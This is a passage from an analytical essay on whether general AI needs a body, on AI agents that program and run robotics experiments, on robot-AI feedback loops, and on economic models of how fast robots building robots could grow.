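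Brooks's later essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* presents a harder problem, using the example of learning Korean from a dictionary written entirely in Korean. A person might make some progress by guessing which entries describe familiar things, but an alien who had never visited Earth couldn't even guess. Brooks argues that a computer likewise can't get meaning from its symbols alone, and that its users supply the meaning.

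This is a good objection to a system that has only processed text. Current models have also trained on captioned images, which is more like having a picture dictionary. When Opus 5.5 receives the word "banana" and moves a gripper to the banana, it has connected the word to the object without a person making the connection for it.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta to start AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". What they lack, in his view, is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state $s_t$ and an imagined action $a_t$:

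$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A system can use a world model to plan its actions, as in model predictive control. According to CNIL's *From language models to world models*, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford calls world models and "spatial intelligence" the next frontier of AI.

LeCun thinks that the method behind language models won't produce a good world model. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one network to turn each observation into an abstract summary and another to predict the next summary. The summaries can leave out details that nobody could predict. The main difficulty is that the first network may learn to produce the same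 summary for everything, in which case the second network's predictions are always correct but useless.

He also has an argument from the amount of data, which 杨 (2026) reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The largest language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, at about three bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, and LeCun puts the flow through the optic nerve at two megabytes per second:

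$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

The training text comes to 60 to 90 terabytes, about as much data as a four-year-old has taken in by sight alone. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By the same arithmetic, an hour spent looking at a bedroom wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes, as much as roughly 24,000 books. People who are blind from birth get none of this visual data, yet they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. Touch and hearing may teach them much of what others learn by sight, but those senses deliver far less than 115 terabytes. Even if text alone isn't enough, engineers can add images and video without building a body.

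LeCun's other evidence is what AI still can't do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in July 2026 he pointed to the absence of domestic robots. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in October he said no robot could yet do a task without training for it, and no car could drive itself everywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. His remark about robots was already partly out of date, because Astra had been doing simple tabletop tasks without demonstrations since September.

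A study of taxi routes is better evidence for a gap. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned sequences of turns rather than a map. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says it isn't clear what a world model should model, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence.

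Even if LeCun is right about world models, it doesn't follow that AI needs a body. In his conversation with Manyika, he describes eight-month-old babies who learn by repeatedly throwing toys off a high chair and watching them fall. But he also mentions astronomy, where people worked out how planets move without being able to act on them. His argument mostly supports training on video and other sensor data, with robots as one useful source.

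### Einstein's lift

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) comes closer to claiming that intelligence requires a body, although he limits the claim to one ability. He argues that language models can find patterns and derive consequences but can't invent the basic principles of a new theory. His test case is general relativity, which had very little evidence for it in advance. Experiments had confirmed Newton's physics with great precision, and astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that only looked for patterns would have had no reason to replace Newton's physics.

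Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed lift accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of objects, the floor rises to meet them, and they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within the lift, gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy thinks this step relied on the remembered feeling of weight, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it.

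His solution is a simulated world where an AI can act, so even he doesn't ask for a physical robot. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes something similar, a language model that can picture a scene when that would help it reason.

Several papers have disputed the claim. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) presents a documented episode as a counterexample and points out that a single counterexample is enough to refute a universal "cannot". *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) concludes that a body may be enough to produce such insights but "does not appear to be necessary in every case". According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), the limit remains debated now that laboratory tests have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by AI systems such as Co-Scientist.

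Those hypotheses may be far less original than general relativity, but almost no human has come up with anything that original, even with a body. If the standard for AGI is a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a system could meet it without making a discovery like Einstein's.

### Theorems, paralysis and a robot arm

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the claim that intelligence is impossible without a body. Zahavy, who treats mathematics separately from physics, notes that language models reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. AI systems have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These systems had no limbs or senses, though many could test their proofs with checking software, the kind of environment that *Intelligence without Robots* recommended. A defender of the embodiment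 thesis can still reply that being good at one field doesn't make a system generally intelligent.

Many people with spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, have never been able to stand or walk, yet their intelligence is typically normal. This is strong evidence that people don't need to move around to develop normal intelligence. Stephen Hawking, the usual example, is weaker evidence because he moved normally until he was about 21. But people with spinal muscular atrophy can still see, hear and feel, and their brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years in ancestors that moved. These cases therefore don't rule out that intelligence depends on having a body at some point in its development or evolution.

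General-purpose models that control robot arms raise the same problem. Connecting a model such as Opus 5.5 to an arm doesn't change its parameters, so when it succeeds without demonstrations, it must have had the knowledge it uses before it had anything like a body. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim that general intelligence is impossible without a body. However, the models learned from photographs that people took and from descriptions by people who had handled the objects. They may also have trained on robot recordings.

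*Abduction Without a Body?* argues that language models already satisfy the embodiment thesis if it means only that competence comes from representations that embodied communities built, because the models train on what those communities produced. In that case, AI may not need a body of its own, even though its intelligence depends on people who have bodies.

The claim that a body adds some abilities has the best support. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra's success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8% after it studied recordings of successful attempts. In a simulated apartment, where it had no such recordings, it struggled to work out how unfamiliar mechanisms operated and where to place its body to use them. Its general training had therefore not taught it everything it needed, but it could learn much of the rest from recordings of other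 attempts. These are all physical skills, and there is much less evidence that a body would make an AI better at law or mathematics.

### Experiments without a body

An AI that has learned everything people have written down will still lack facts that nobody has discovered. Reasoning alone won't reveal whether a new alloy cracks in the cold or how a new drug affects the liver, so somebody has to test them. But whoever designs an experiment doesn't have to carry it out. Einstein predicted that gravity bends starlight, and Arthur Eddington measured the effect years later. An AI could likewise send instructions to a human technician or a laboratory robot.

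One drawback of working through somebody else is that information gets lost, as it did when the Apple team gave the controlling model descriptions instead of camera images. A technician who reports that a liquid "went cloudy" may leave out how fast it happened or where it started. An AI would probably do better with the raw measurements and a video.

Without a body, an AI also needs people to run its physical trials, which adds to the cost of each one. A baby can drop a spoon fifty times in a morning for free, but paying a technician to do the same for an AI would be impractical. A body is therefore most useful for learning everyday physics, which takes a huge number of cheap trials, although video and simulators can replace many of them. It is much less useful when each trial is slow and expensive. For example, having a body would not help an AI shorten a three-year drug trial it had designed.

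Slow experiments can hold back even a very intelligent system. Suppose a project needs 50 rounds, each with two days of thinking and five days of laboratory work. A human team would need 350 days. An AI that did the thinking instantly would still need 250 days. A body would help only if it did the laboratory work faster or ran several experiments at once. Slow progress in robotics therefore need not delay AGI in the cognitive sense, but a shortage of laboratories and laboratory staff could delay many of its discoveries.

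## AI that does robotics research, and what robots give back to AI

Robotics research depends on experiments, so an AI that does it needs robots to test its ideas on. In 2026, several groups gave AI systems robots for this purpose. If this research improves robots, and those robots then help to produce better AI, the two fields form a feedback loop. The evidence is much stronger for some links in that loop than for others.

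| Link | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents connect to robots and program them | Observed on real robots |
| AI agents run the experiments that train a policy | Observed on a small fleet |
| AI writes simulations, rewards and training data | Observed, with mixed results |
| Data from working robots improves robot policies | Observed |
| Robot data improves general AI | Weak |
| Automated laboratories speed up AI | Only argued |
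| Robots build and run computing infrastructure | Observed for a few jobs, but the effect on AI progress is only argued |

### A robot dog and a drone

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked both to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the Claude team completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot's camera and laser scanner. The other team believed false information it found online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and eventually needed a hint. With only two teams, that one mistake could explain much of the difference.

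Ten months later, Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks both teams had completed, the team without Claude had needed 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in the follow-up, *Project Fetch*, that Opus 4.7 needed 9 minutes and 35 seconds. They attribute the improvement to general scaling, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

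This is the most direct evidence that AI shortens robotics work, because it compares the same tasks with and without AI. But the people were beginners, much of the work was finding out how to communicate with an unfamiliar robot, and none of the tasks required a new walking policy. The model still couldn't program the robot to fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball, but the robot pushed the ball clumsily. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded.

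Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a collaboration with Andon Labs, tested whether models could program a drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and set a baseline for each with algorithms its staff wrote with the help of coding agents. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the baseline at least once on every part except building a 3D map of the office, but its average run did so on only three parts. On a real drone, Claude Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the baseline did, but it also flew into a wall that its faulty map showed as a doorway.

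### ASPIRE's library of repairs

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, tried to make coding agents faster at programming robots as they gain debugging experience, as human engineers are. Their system, from NVIDIA and four universities, assigns one agent to each task. The agent writes a program from ready-made routines for seeing, grasping and moving, runs it, and reads a log of each routine's inputs and outputs.

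In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a radio from a table, but it saw the radio and never reached it. The log showed that the path planner had rejected every destination because each was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, where the collision rules didn't allow the robot to stand. The agent changed the program to approach from other angles, and the robot picked up the radio. ASPIRE then stored the repair as a general skill for reaching objects near obstacles. A second agent has to reproduce a success before ASPIRE adds a skill to its library.

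The detailed logs mattered most. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, they raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 14% to 62%. Adding a search that tries several competing programs and refines the best ones raised it to 72%. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, reached 96–99% without the search. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), Jim Fan was referring to ASPIRE when he described an overnight jump to about 99%. That jump therefore probably started from between 62% and 72%.

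Lu and colleagues also tested whether skills from simulation help on a different, real robot. An agent programmed three tasks, once with a relevant skill from the library and once without.

| Task | Tokens without the skill (millions) | Tokens with it (millions) | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 | 5.1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 | 6.6 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
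| Open and push a drawer | 334.9 | 81.7 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The savings are large, but the researchers had picked a matching skill for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have found the right one in a big library.

In another experiment, Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real arms. It failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the next two, while the average time per face turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then 3. Part of this drop occurred because the three attempts contained 3, 5 and 25 turns, so the last one spread fixed work, such as reading the colours, over more turns. A person still had to scramble the cube and reset the scene.

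### ENPIRE's eight robots

Resetting the scene is tedious and takes up much of a robotics researcher's day. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents automate it. They set up eight stations, each with two robot arms, a graphics processor and its own agent. People first recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. The agents used these recordings to write one program that checks whether an attempt has worked and another that resets the scene. For example, when the robot practised inserting a graphics card into a motherboard, it also had to pull the card out again.

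After that, people left the research to the agents. Each agent read papers, proposed an idea, changed the training code, ran it on its robot and studied the result. The agents shared code through Git, which programmers use to merge each other's changes, and copied what worked for other agents. In one run on inserting pins into 4 mm holes, the agents listed at least 76 ideas. The best one, which kept a reinforcement-learning policy close to the demonstrated movements, added 10.8 percentage points to the success rate.

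Going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time needed to learn Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, from about five hours to two. For pin insertion, it fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. So eight times the equipment made the research a little over twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a standard formula for work that is only partly divisible, gives a rough idea of the limit:

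$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/N}$$

Here $S$ is the speed-up from $N$ robots and $f$ is the share of the work that they can divide among themselves. A speed-up of 2.5 with eight robots implies that $f$ is about 0.69, so unlimited robots would make the work only about 3.2 times as fast. The real limit may be lower because, as the fleet grew, agents spent more time reading each other's results while their robots stood idle. Token use also rose faster than the number of robots.

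These figures measure the time saved by adding robots and agents, not the time saved by replacing human engineers. Xiao and colleagues do report that pin insertion reached 100% sooner than with a leading method that keeps a person involved, but the other tasks had no comparable test against engineers.

The headline success rate of 99% should also be interpreted carefully because it allows up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a policy that worked only 40% of the time would succeed at least once in nine attempts about 99% of the time. Retrying is a useful skill, but each retry takes time on a production line.

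### Better robots or better research?

AI also creates the rewards, tasks and simulations used to train robot policies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward for reinforcement learning as code and revises it based on the training results. RoboTwin 2.0 generates simulated tasks, uses logs and images to fix the broken ones, and then produces movements for training. F4R starts from a robot's failures. After a person films the scene with a smartphone, F4R rebuilds it as a simulation, trains the policy there and redeploys it.

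More generated data isn't always better. On the household benchmark RoboCasa365, a mixture that included machine-generated demonstrations produced worse policies than human demonstrations alone. Another study in the survey found that data collected by robots themselves isn't necessarily more useful than extra human demonstrations.

Han and colleagues also separate two claims that people often run together, that a robot has improved and that the process of improving it has improved. To test the second, they propose starting two research procedures, an old one $\varphi$ and a revised one $\varphi'$, from the same policy $x_0$ with the same budget:

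$$\Delta G = G(\varphi') - G(\varphi), \qquad G(\varphi) = J(U_\varphi(x_0)) - J(x_0)$$

$U_\varphi(x_0)$ is the policy that the procedure produces, and $J$ is its score on tasks withheld from both procedures. A positive $\Delta G$ means that the revised procedure is better at improving robots. For an explosive feedback loop, each revised procedure would have to produce a still better one.

The ASPIRE trials on real robots come close to such a test, since the same agent needed fewer tokens when it had a stored skill. In ENPIRE, notes from pin insertion similarly helped the agents train a policy for inserting graphics cards. In both cases, though, the AI model stayed the same and only its notes improved, as in the Apple team's practice experiments. Switching to newer models raised ASPIRE's success in simulation by more than 30 percentage points, but robots probably contributed little to the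 creation of those models.

### What robot data has done for AI

Robots clearly produce data that helps other robots. In Han and colleagues' Learning While Deploying system, 16 robots gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience across eight tasks, and success at restocking a freezer rose from 92% to 97%. Robot data can also make other data more useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that recordings of people helped a VLA only after it had trained on sufficiently varied robot data. The recordings then nearly doubled its performance in situations that the robot data had not covered.

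For a full loop, robot data would also have to make general models better at work that involves no robot. The best hint of that comes from *Embodied-R1.5* (2026), which describes training a small vision-language model, with 8 billion parameters, on physical reasoning. The model's scores on seven general vision benchmarks hardly fell, and two of them rose, including its score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. But the training covered more than robot movements, and two gains out of seven could easily have a cause other than the robot data.

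Other teams take precautions in case robot training damages a model's general abilities. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), the training data included 3.4% ordinary images and text to limit "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites old abilities. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) describes a similar precaution to protect reasoning. These precautions suggest that robot data does not reliably improve a model's other abilities.

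The result might be different for a frontier model trained on a little robot data among trillions of other tokens. A good test would train two copies of such a model, one with robot recordings and one with the same amount of ordinary video, and compare them on mathematics, programming and science. None of these studies does that. So far, the transfer has been mostly from general AI to robots.

Automated laboratories could supply a different kind of data. Machines that choose and run their own biology experiments have existed since at least 2004, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the early ones used fixed apparatus and never wrote their own tools. A modern version might find a better material for chips, which would help AI indirectly. But Han and colleagues warn that a laboratory's success at making materials doesn't show that its research method is improving.

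### Robots that build for AI

Robots could also help AI through labour. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a career-advice charity, makes the case roughly as follows:

1. AI without robots eventually runs out of useful work, perhaps when everybody already has a hundred digital experts checking each decision.
2. An extra chip then earns less than it costs, so AI stops expanding.
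3. Robots would give AI physical work to do, including building solar panels, chip plants and more robots.
4. So robots would let the expansion continue.

The argument is plausible, but it applies to a time when AI has taken over most desk work. Until then, robots speed up AI only if they build its infrastructure sooner or more cheaply than people would.

Robots have started to do a little of this. At Hyperion, Meta's largest data-centre project, 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are helping to build the solar power supply, as Ticong reports in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (2026). Ten of these machines together drive nearly 1,000 piles a day, according to ServerNews' *Meta✴ отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (2026). Meta is also testing robot arms from several firms for data-centre maintenance, as Wilkins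 reports in *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (2026). The arms' jobs include restarting equipment and handling network connections, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*.

These are narrow, repetitive jobs. Thibault writes in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) that small machines for repetitive tasks have had the most success in construction, though this is beginning to change. Building sites are difficult for robots because they change every day. Cost is a problem beyond construction too. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of them.

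Faster pile-driving also doesn't necessarily mean an earlier data centre. If the electrical transformers arrive in December, driving the piles in June instead of August saves wages but doesn't open the data centre sooner. Chip plants built by robots are further off still. Automated carriers have long moved silicon wafers within these plants, but people build the plants themselves. ENPIRE's graphics-card task is a small step towards robots that assemble computers, and so far it has been done only in a laboratory.

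### Why physical trials are slow

Xiao and colleagues note that Eureka could run thousands of simulated attempts per minute. A real robot might manage one per minute. At that rate, eight robots would need more than six hours to complete the roughly 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure needed to show 99.9% reliability, and they would have to start again after any failure.

Real equipment also changes between attempts. Han and colleagues point out that moving an arm back to its starting position doesn't cool its motors or repair a worn object. Calibration drifts, so a stored skill can stop working even though its code hasn't changed. Hardware also breaks, so ENPIRE's grippers have a force limit that makes a bad insertion stall instead of damaging the unattended robot.

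Simulation avoids much of this, which is why Andon Labs recreated its drone tests in software. But it is an unreliable substitute for testing on real robots. All three of ENPIRE's coding agents solved Push-T in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and movement varied from one attempt to the next.

Developing new hardware is slower still. ASPIRE and ENPIRE changed only the software on arms that people had already bought and assembled. If a new gripper takes three weeks to make and ship, a team that tests one version at a time can try about 17 a year, however quickly an AI designs them. Ordering several versions at once or having a workshop next door would help, but both need machines and people to make the parts.

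## How fast an economy of robots building robots could grow

If robots ran the workshops that make robot parts such as grippers, and the metal refineries and power stations that supply those workshops, people could get more parts without hiring anybody. Robots could also build more workshops, which would make more robots. This feedback loop is called the industrial explosion. Its speed is usually measured by how long the number of robots or the output of factories takes to double. The world's stock of robots most recently took about six years to double, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They tentatively estimate that a fully automated economy could double its robots in about a year, and Binder gets a similar figure for physical output by a different method.

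### Workers that a factory can make

If a factory owner buys more lathes but can't find anyone to operate them, the new lathes produce nothing. Binder thinks this is why people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots can operate lathes and factories can make robots, the owner can buy the operators along with the lathes, so reinvesting far more becomes profitable.

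Growth from robots building robots doesn't need new inventions. Economists usually hold that the richest countries can keep growing only through new ideas, in models that assume nobody can manufacture workers. Some economists have dropped that assumption, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automated research.

An imaginary economy with a single product shows what determines the speed. The product is a general-purpose machine that makes more machines, and the owners reinvest everything. The growth rate is

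$$g = \frac{1-a}{k} - d$$

where $a$ is the amount of input (such as steel and electricity) that production uses up per unit of output, $k$ is the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and $d$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. One unit of capital produces $1/k$ units of output a year. Production uses up $a/k$ of that, replacements take $d$, and the remainder is new capital. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$.

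With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$, $k = 0.6$ and $d = 0.1$, the growth rate is about 0.73 a year and the economy doubles in about 11 months. Changing only $k$ gives very different results:

| Capital per unit of yearly output ($k$) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 0.07 | 10 years |
| 5 | 0 | Never |

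In the last row, the economy spends its whole surplus on replacing worn-out machines. Owners can also lower $k$ by running the same machines at night.

Davidson and Hadshar make a rough version of this calculation with real data. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. (The Forethought note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value in new equipment. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, based on their guess that AI managers would get two to four times as much out of the same factories.

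Robots can take longer to double in number than to earn back their price, because doubling them repeatedly also requires doubling the factories, steel mills and power stations. Binder's robot earns back its price in six weeks, but that price covers only a small share of the factory that made it. Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. When they include the cost of building new factories, the doubling time rises to between one and two years. If AI also replaces the paid desk work that goes into making robots, they estimate that the doubling time falls back to about a year.

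### The US economy, industry by industry

Real economies make many products, and each industry needs the others. Binder therefore uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

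The most recent detailed US tables describe 402 industries in 2017. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind Binder's article, uses 398 of them and adds two new ones, for robots and computing. Each number in the one-product formula becomes a table. The entry $A_{ij}$ gives the dollars of product $i$ that industry $j$ uses up per dollar of output, so one entry gives the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. $B_{ij}$ gives the stock of product $i$ that industry $j$ needs as capital, and $D_{ij}$ the amount it needs each year for replacements. If $x$ lists the sizes of all the industries, steady growth at rate $g$ requires

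$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,B\,x$$

The left side is how much of each product remains after some is used for production and replacements, and the right side is how much the new factories need. John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. For a single industry, the equation reduces to the formula above.

The series starts with free labour and adds one complication after another. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

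| Complication added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 16 | 12 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to put to use, buildings 6 | 18 | 14 |
| People consume roughly half of what they could reinvest | 36 | 26 |

Binder's article gives rounder figures of about a year, well under two years with construction delays, and about 20 months if owners reinvest half of the output. The 20-month figure is lower than the table's 26 months, probably because it leaves out construction delays.

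Much more expensive robots would slow growth only modestly. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, since it works day and night. If both the robots and the computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants running around the clock rises from 11 months to 18. If robots instead did a tenth as much work, the doubling time would rise by roughly the same amount. In the fastest-growing economy, robot factories account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1%.

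The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser data for 18 rich countries. After he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked unreliable, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, and the longest, Germany's, was 1.8.

Delays deserve a closer look, because they cost more as growth gets faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a one-product economy to show why. If the economy would grow at rate $r$ without delays, and new capital takes $\tau$ years to start working, the actual growth rate satisfies

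$$g = r\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $r = 0.73$, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 15, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 23. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install much of the material near the end.

The tables describe how Americans made things in 2017, when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. An economy with cheap robots wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or cabs on its trucks, and it might return to some old methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel, so it would be the better design if robots were cheap. Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. When he allows for such changes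 in production, using methods that people have already used somewhere, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Changing most of the inputs by a factor of two or three still leaves a doubling time of a few years at most. The weak point is the assumption that robots and AI can do every job in these industries. Robots can't yet run a machine shop, since they still struggle with simpler tasks such as inserting a plug, which they failed to do in all 11 attempts.

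### Why the first doubling takes longer

A country that got capable robots tomorrow would not start doubling every year, because it would have too many restaurants and too few machine-tool makers. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the changeover would take. In a simple version, investors put a share $s$ of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If $\kappa$ is the amount of capital per unit of GDP, total output doubles after

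$$T = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{g\,\kappa}{s}\right)$$

About 13% of US GDP now goes into physical capital. If all of it went into the automated sector, output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of it did, doubling would take about twelve years. The wait grows slowly as this share shrinks because it depends on the share's logarithm. Even a small automated sector eventually outgrows the rest of the economy if it keeps doubling.

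A more detailed version follows 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Among the important industries, electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital. With a half-year construction delay and half of output going to investment, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, although suppliers may not be able to make enough parts for that in the near term.

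These times come from an optimiser that plans the whole economy with perfect foresight. Real investors would put money into the wrong factories, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked. On the other hand, if companies automate gradually before AGI arrives, part of the changeover will already be done. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and builders. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

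### AI managers before robot workers

Davidson and Hadshar take that last idea much further. They distinguish the industrial explosion from the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, and expect the industrial one to start later. Companies have far more records of desk work than of physical work, and software avoids many real-world complications. Forethought's note also gives two reasons why the industrial explosion would be slower at first:

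- AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology probably takes one to four years.
- A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained the first, but would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

The researchers expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone and get advice on each step, while AI reorganises the factory and coordinates large projects. This stage could begin while robots are still clumsy. In the second, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A whole set of factories makes these machines together, so no single robot has to copy itself. In the third, which the researchers call nanotechnology, tiny machines build things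 at the scale of atoms.

They estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The figure comes from three factors:

| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | about 2 |
| Average firms become as well run as the best | about 3 |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 |
| Product | about 10 |

Some evidence supports the first two factors. In studies of mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But the factors overlap, since well-run firms are more productive partly because they get more out of their workers. AI also probably can't give every firm a top firm's advantages, such as a good location or newer equipment. In his own series, Binder treats only about a third of the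 productivity gap between factories as something AI could close.

Machines are another limit. The growth rates in Binder's tables imply that running every US plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment. Most of a tenfold increase would have to come from better methods or new machines, and new machines take years to build. AI-directed labour could help a lot to start an industrial explosion, but a tenfold effect looks like an optimistic guess.

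### From a year to a few weeks

After the first robot factories, growth itself might speed up. If making a robot becomes twice as easy, the growth rate doubles. In most of the industries that Forethought lists, costs halve after production has doubled somewhere between one and ten times. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes $b$ doublings, the number of robots $N$ grows as

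$$\frac{dN}{dt} = g_0\,N\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{1/b}$$

where $N_0$ is the starting number and $g_0$ the starting growth rate. This equation reaches infinity after $b/g_0$ years. Starting from yearly doubling, with $b = 3$, that is a little over four years. Nothing physical grows infinitely fast, so something else has to set the limit.

To estimate how fast such an economy could eventually double, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Flies have brains and respond to their surroundings, so they conclude that machines able to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks. They also check whether robots would fill the Earth before growth became that fast. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet could power about $10^{14}$ humanoids using 100 watts each, a billion times the roughly 100,000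 built by 2025. Extending the cost curves over that range cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days in the cautious case, and to less than a second in the most favourable one.

The researchers extrapolate these curves so far that they get an absurd doubling time of less than a second. The animals are weak evidence too. A fruit fly grows from food that other organisms have already made, and it can't build a steel mill or a chip. Its doubling time shows that complicated moving things can copy themselves quickly, but not that an industrial economy can.

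Some readers instead argued that the note's growth estimates are too slow. They said evolution probably hasn't found the fastest possible design, so engineers can beat the speed at which flies and rats multiply. Others expected a superintelligent AI to go straight to nanotechnology and skip the years of robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year figure assumes today's physical technology, and they say growth could be faster if AI develops nanotechnology first. But such an AI would still have to run experiments, and nobody knows how many. The critics are right that biology doesn't limit how fast robots could multiply, but that alone is no reason to expect AI to develop nanotechnology quickly.

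Energy sets a firmer limit. A power source can't copy itself faster than it produces the energy needed to build another, so if its energy payback time is $T_E$, the economy's growth rate can't exceed $1/T_E$. For today's large solar farms, the payback time is about 1.6 years, and in an economy that runs on them, electricity becomes the tightest constraint. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system designed to be built quickly, with parts that need to last only one year instead of 25. Its panels are thin plastic films, similar to the sheets farmers lay over soil. Including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system produces the energy needed to build it in about ten days. When the factories and the main delays are also included, its doubling time could be as short as 16 days.

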